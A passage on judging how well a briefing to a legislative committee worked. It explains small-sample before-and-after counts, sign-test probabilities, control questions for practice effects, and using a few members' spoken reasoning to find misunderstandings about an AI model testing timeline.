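If five committee members answer correctly before the briefing and seven do afterwards, the briefer knows that the other five still need help. This is useful even though the change is far too small to show that the briefing worked.

Only a very consistent change could rule out chance. If the briefing had no effect, each member whose answer changed would be as likely to get worse as to improve. Six changed answers would then all go in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Five would do so about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Even six improvements with nobody getting worse could be due to practice. The briefer can check for that by adding an equally difficult question on something the briefing didn't cover. If those answers improve just as much, the briefing probably wasn't the reason.

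A small group is better for finding misunderstandings than for measuring how common they are. If 20% of similar legislators share a misunderstanding, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 will have it (1 − 0.8¹²). The briefer can ask a few members to explain their answers aloud and note where their reasoning goes wrong. A member who says that no new models appear during the 14-week test might have missed the word "immediately", or might assume that a company would never use an untested model. The briefer could reword the question in the first case but would need to change the briefing in the second, perhaps by drawing the July-to-October training dates above a 12-week bar. Rehearsing with a few legislative staff could reveal the same problem before the committee meets.
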